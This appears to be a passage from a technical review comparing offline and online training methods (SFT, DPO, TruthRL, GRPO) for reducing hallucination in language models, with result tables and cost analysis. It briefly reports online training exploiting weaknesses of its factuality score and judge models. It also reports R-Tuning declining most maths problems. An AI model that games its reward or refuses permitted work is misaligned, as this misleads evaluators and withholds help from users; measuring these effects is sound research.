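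Their explanation is that training on a model's own answers tends to change the model less. Suppose a model answers "Bell" 30% of the time, "Alexander Graham Bell" 10%, and gives a wrong name 60%. Rewarding either correct wording moves the model towards using them 75% and 25% of the time, the same ratio as before. The KL divergence of the resulting model from the starting one is $\log 2.5 = 0.92$. If all the SFT targets use the full name, training moves the model towards always giving the full name, with a divergence of $\log 10 = 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, online training with a right/wrong reward converges to the always-correct model that is closest to the starting one.

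The researchers also measured how well the divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. It predicted best when computed in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than online training when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing behavior. The advantage therefore comes from the answers used in training, and a developer could get it without reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data may be enough.

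Shenfeld and colleagues tested one offline preference method, SimPO, a relative of DPO, and found that it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. But its preferred answers came from the SFT data and its rejected answers from another model. In work on hallucination, both answers usually come from the model being trained, so DPO on those pairs might cause less forgetting than SimPO did.

### The same fact score, offline and online

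Chen, Asai and colleagues tested both ideas by comparing SFT, DPO and three online rewards on two Qwen3 models. The table lists the 8B model's result before each slash and the 4B model's after it. The general score averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
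| None | 61.9% / 66.2% | 60.6% / 68.7% | 61.6 / 58.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% / 63.8% | 60.2% / 69.2% | 61.2 / 57.4 |
| DPO | 53.4% / 58.7% | 57.2% / 68.5% | 61.2 / 58.1 |
| Online, quality judge | 65.4% / 68.1% | 58.4% / 67.2% | 60.6 / 56.7 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% / 46.9% | 42.3% / 62.2% | 59.6 / 57.5 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% / 37.7% | 27.6% / 41.9% | 62.2 / 58.2 |

The fairest comparison is between DPO and online training with VeriScore, because both used the share of supported claims as the score. Online training raised this score more effectively, and its hallucination rate on long answers was 13 percentage points lower than DPO's at 8B and 12 points lower at 4B. But it also exploited the score's weaknesses more, and the 8B model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with a drop to 53.0 with DPO.

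The general scores offer little evidence that models forget less with online training. On the 8B model, DPO did better than two of the three online rewards. Most of the loss with VeriScore came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a model judges the answers. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed, so the loss looks more like a change in how the model writes than a loss of knowledge.

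Binary RAR did better still, but Chen, Asai and colleagues did not try DPO with this reward, so the difference between DPO and Binary RAR combines the effect of a different reward with the effect of online training. They explain that building pairs would be inefficient because many prompts would yield only passing or only failing answers. GRPO has the same problem with groups in which every reward is equal. If one answer in ten passes, 57% of groups of eight contain both passing and failing answers, and each of these groups could supply a DPO pair. With a general quality score as the reward, online training left the 8B model with a long-answer hallucination rate 12 points higher than DPO did.

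Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for online training. After the initial fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further with either DPO or GRPO. The figures are averages over their six sets of long-answer questions.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
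| SFT, then GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The main GRPO model was only 0.3 points more precise than the DPO model, and each was ahead on three of the six sets. Its clearest advantage was in win rate, which was 16.6 points higher. The DPO pairs rewarded only precision, so the GRPO run with only the precision reward is a closer match. That run beat DPO by 1.9 points of precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate. Adding the relevance reward raised the win rate by another 10.9 points, so about two thirds of the main model's win-rate advantage came from the relevance reward. A developer could also filter DPO pairs for relevance, but the paper does not test this.

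DPO may also have been at a disadvantage because of where its training answers came from. The researchers appear to have sampled them from the original Llama model, with two worked examples in the prompt, rather than from the fine-tuned model that DPO started from. If so, the pairs were already slightly out of date when DPO began.

The amount of online training may explain why the two papers disagree. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored only about 16,000 answers during online training. Chen, Asai and colleagues scored 128,000 in their VeriScore run, which took 1,000 steps with 16 questions per step and eight answers to each question. In the first paper, online training with a precision reward improved precision by 14 points, compared with 12 for DPO. In the second, it improved precision by 21 points, compared with 9 for DPO. This fits the pattern in *DeepSeekMath*, where online training did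 better only later in the run. The papers also used different models and test questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### When the model may decline

Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with DPO and iterative DPO on short questions. In iterative DPO, the developer builds new preference pairs with the latest model after each round of training. The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

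| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| Online, right/wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
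| Online, right/wrong reward with knowledge labels | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7% |
| Online, three-way reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL and the third round of iterative DPO gave almost the same share of right answers, but TruthRL gave 13 points fewer wrong ones. Iterative DPO gave 16 points fewer wrong answers than online training with a right/wrong reward, so a well-chosen preference method can beat online training that uses the wrong reward. The hallucination rate of iterative DPO was also lower than those of two older reinforcement-learning methods, RLHF (49.6%) and RLKF (35.4%).

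The DPO baseline trained the model toward a different goal from TruthRL's. For unknown questions, which the model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts, the DPO pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. For all other questions, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one. So if the model had answered a question correctly only twice, no pair encouraged it to decline. TruthRL encourages declining on such a question, because guesses would nearly always be wrong.

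The online run with knowledge labels is a better match for DPO, because both encouraged declining only on the same unknown questions. Its hallucination rate was 12.8 points below DPO's, which is a rough estimate of the effect of online training. Switching to the three-way reward lowered the rate by another 19.5 points, so the reward accounted for more of TruthRL's lead over DPO than online training did.

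Measured by right answers minus wrong ones, the best round of iterative DPO roughly matched online training, scoring 12.6 points against 11.7 for the online run with knowledge labels. A developer could bring DPO closer to the three-way reward by adding pairs for every question that prefer a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues' DPO experiments did not include such pairs.

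Iterative DPO was unstable, though. Its hallucination rate rose by 11 points between the third and fourth rounds, and its share of right answers fell. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeated offline training can't balance trying new answers with reinforcing good ones, but they don't test this explanation. A developer could use a separate set of questions to decide when to stop. The comparison above instead uses the third round, chosen after seeing the test results, which makes iterative DPO look somewhat better than it would in practice.

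### R-Tuning's low hallucination rate

R-Tuning, the supervised method that replaces the targets for unknown questions with "I don't know", had a lower average hallucination rate than TruthRL in one setting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
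| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

TruthRL gave nearly twice as many right answers as R-Tuning, with only 1.6 points more wrong ones. A user would prefer R-Tuning here only if they considered a wrong answer more than five times as bad as a right answer is good. On two of the four sets, R-Tuning scored higher on right answers minus wrong ones, by about one point or less. In the other three combinations of model and documents, TruthRL's hallucination rate was 13 to 30 points lower.

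R-Tuning also did badly outside the subject used for training. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with each method, then tested it on GSM8K's mathematics problems. After R-Tuning, the model declined 91.3% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. It had answered 83.0% correctly before training, and it answered 84.6% correctly after TruthRL and 16.3% after ordinary SFT.

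Most of this damage probably came from the form of the training targets. R-Tuning and SFT trained on reference answers, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained on the model's own reasoning, chosen because it led to a correct answer or, on unknown questions, to "I don't know". Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also offline, but it kept 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K. On factual questions with documents available, however, it hallucinated almost as often as the untrained Llama model (53.5% against 54.1%).

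### How far to trust the comparisons

In all three papers, the researchers who proposed the new method also ran the baselines, and they had more reason to improve their own method than the baselines. The papers also share co-authors. Rulin Shao and Wen-tau Yih co-wrote both TruthRL and *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and Ilia Kulikov and Jason Weston co-wrote both *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and the study by Lanchantin and colleagues. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

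The baselines did get some tuning. Wei and colleagues describe an extensive search over three batch sizes, six learning rates and one to three passes through the data. They chose different settings for SFT, DPO and online training, which suggests that they did not just reuse the settings that suited TruthRL. But the search they describe did not cover DPO's $\beta$ or the way they built the pairs. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained SFT for one pass because it gave the best balance, and DPO for four. Neither paper matches the approach of Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the best results from many settings of each method. The 11-point change between two rounds of iterative DPO shows how much a result can depend on when training stops.

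The amount of training data differed too. Judging by their step counts, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on at least 8,000 questions. With eight answers per question, SFT and DPO had at least 64,000 scored answers to draw on. The online VeriScore run scored 128,000 answers and the Binary RAR run about 256,000. Online training also used all the answers in a group when their rewards differed, while DPO used two of every eight and SFT used one. More pairs per question might have helped DPO.

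All the direct comparisons used models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. TruthRL helped a larger model less, lowering the average hallucination rate of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 28.6% to 21.0%, compared with a reduction of more than 30 points for the 8B Llama model. Wei and colleagues give no DPO result for the 70B model, so it isn't clear whether online training still outperforms DPO at that size. The 70B model was also their standard judge, so its own scores warrant caution.

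Model judges may favor online training more generally. Online training gives a model thousands of chances to find wordings that the judge accepts, while DPO uses one fixed set of judgments. Wei and colleagues used the same judge to compute the reward and score the main results, though two other judges gave TruthRL similar scores. Chen, Asai and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing, and online VeriScore still beat DPO by 12 to 13 points on long answers. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but human checks of both models' answers would be stronger evidence than another model judge.

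### Costs

DPO's training stage takes less computation than online reinforcement learning, but preparing its data can take a lot. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question to label the questions for R-Tuning and DPO. An online run with groups of eight would need 32 passes through the questions to sample that many. Iterative DPO would need 1,024 answers per question if it repeated the full labeling procedure before each of four rounds. TruthRL with the three-way reward doesn't need these labels, because it uses the answers it already samples during training.

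Online training needs more hardware for long answers because checking them is slow. A long answer may need dozens of searches and verdicts, while a short one needs only one comparison with a reference. For long answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 8 H100 graphics processors for SFT, 16 for DPO and 72 for online training. Wei and colleagues trained their 7B and 8B models on short answers with eight H100s.

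Waiting for the checker slows online training. The original VeriScore program takes two minutes per answer, so even with enough machines to check a whole batch at once, the developer would wait more than three hours in every 100 steps. With semi-online DPO and an update every 100 steps, the developer could sample and check the answers for all 100 steps together. The wait could then be as short as two minutes with many more machines, or longer with fewer. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this schedule did not reduce accuracy on mathematics. If the same holds for factual questions, developers could use slower and more careful checkers than fully online training allows.
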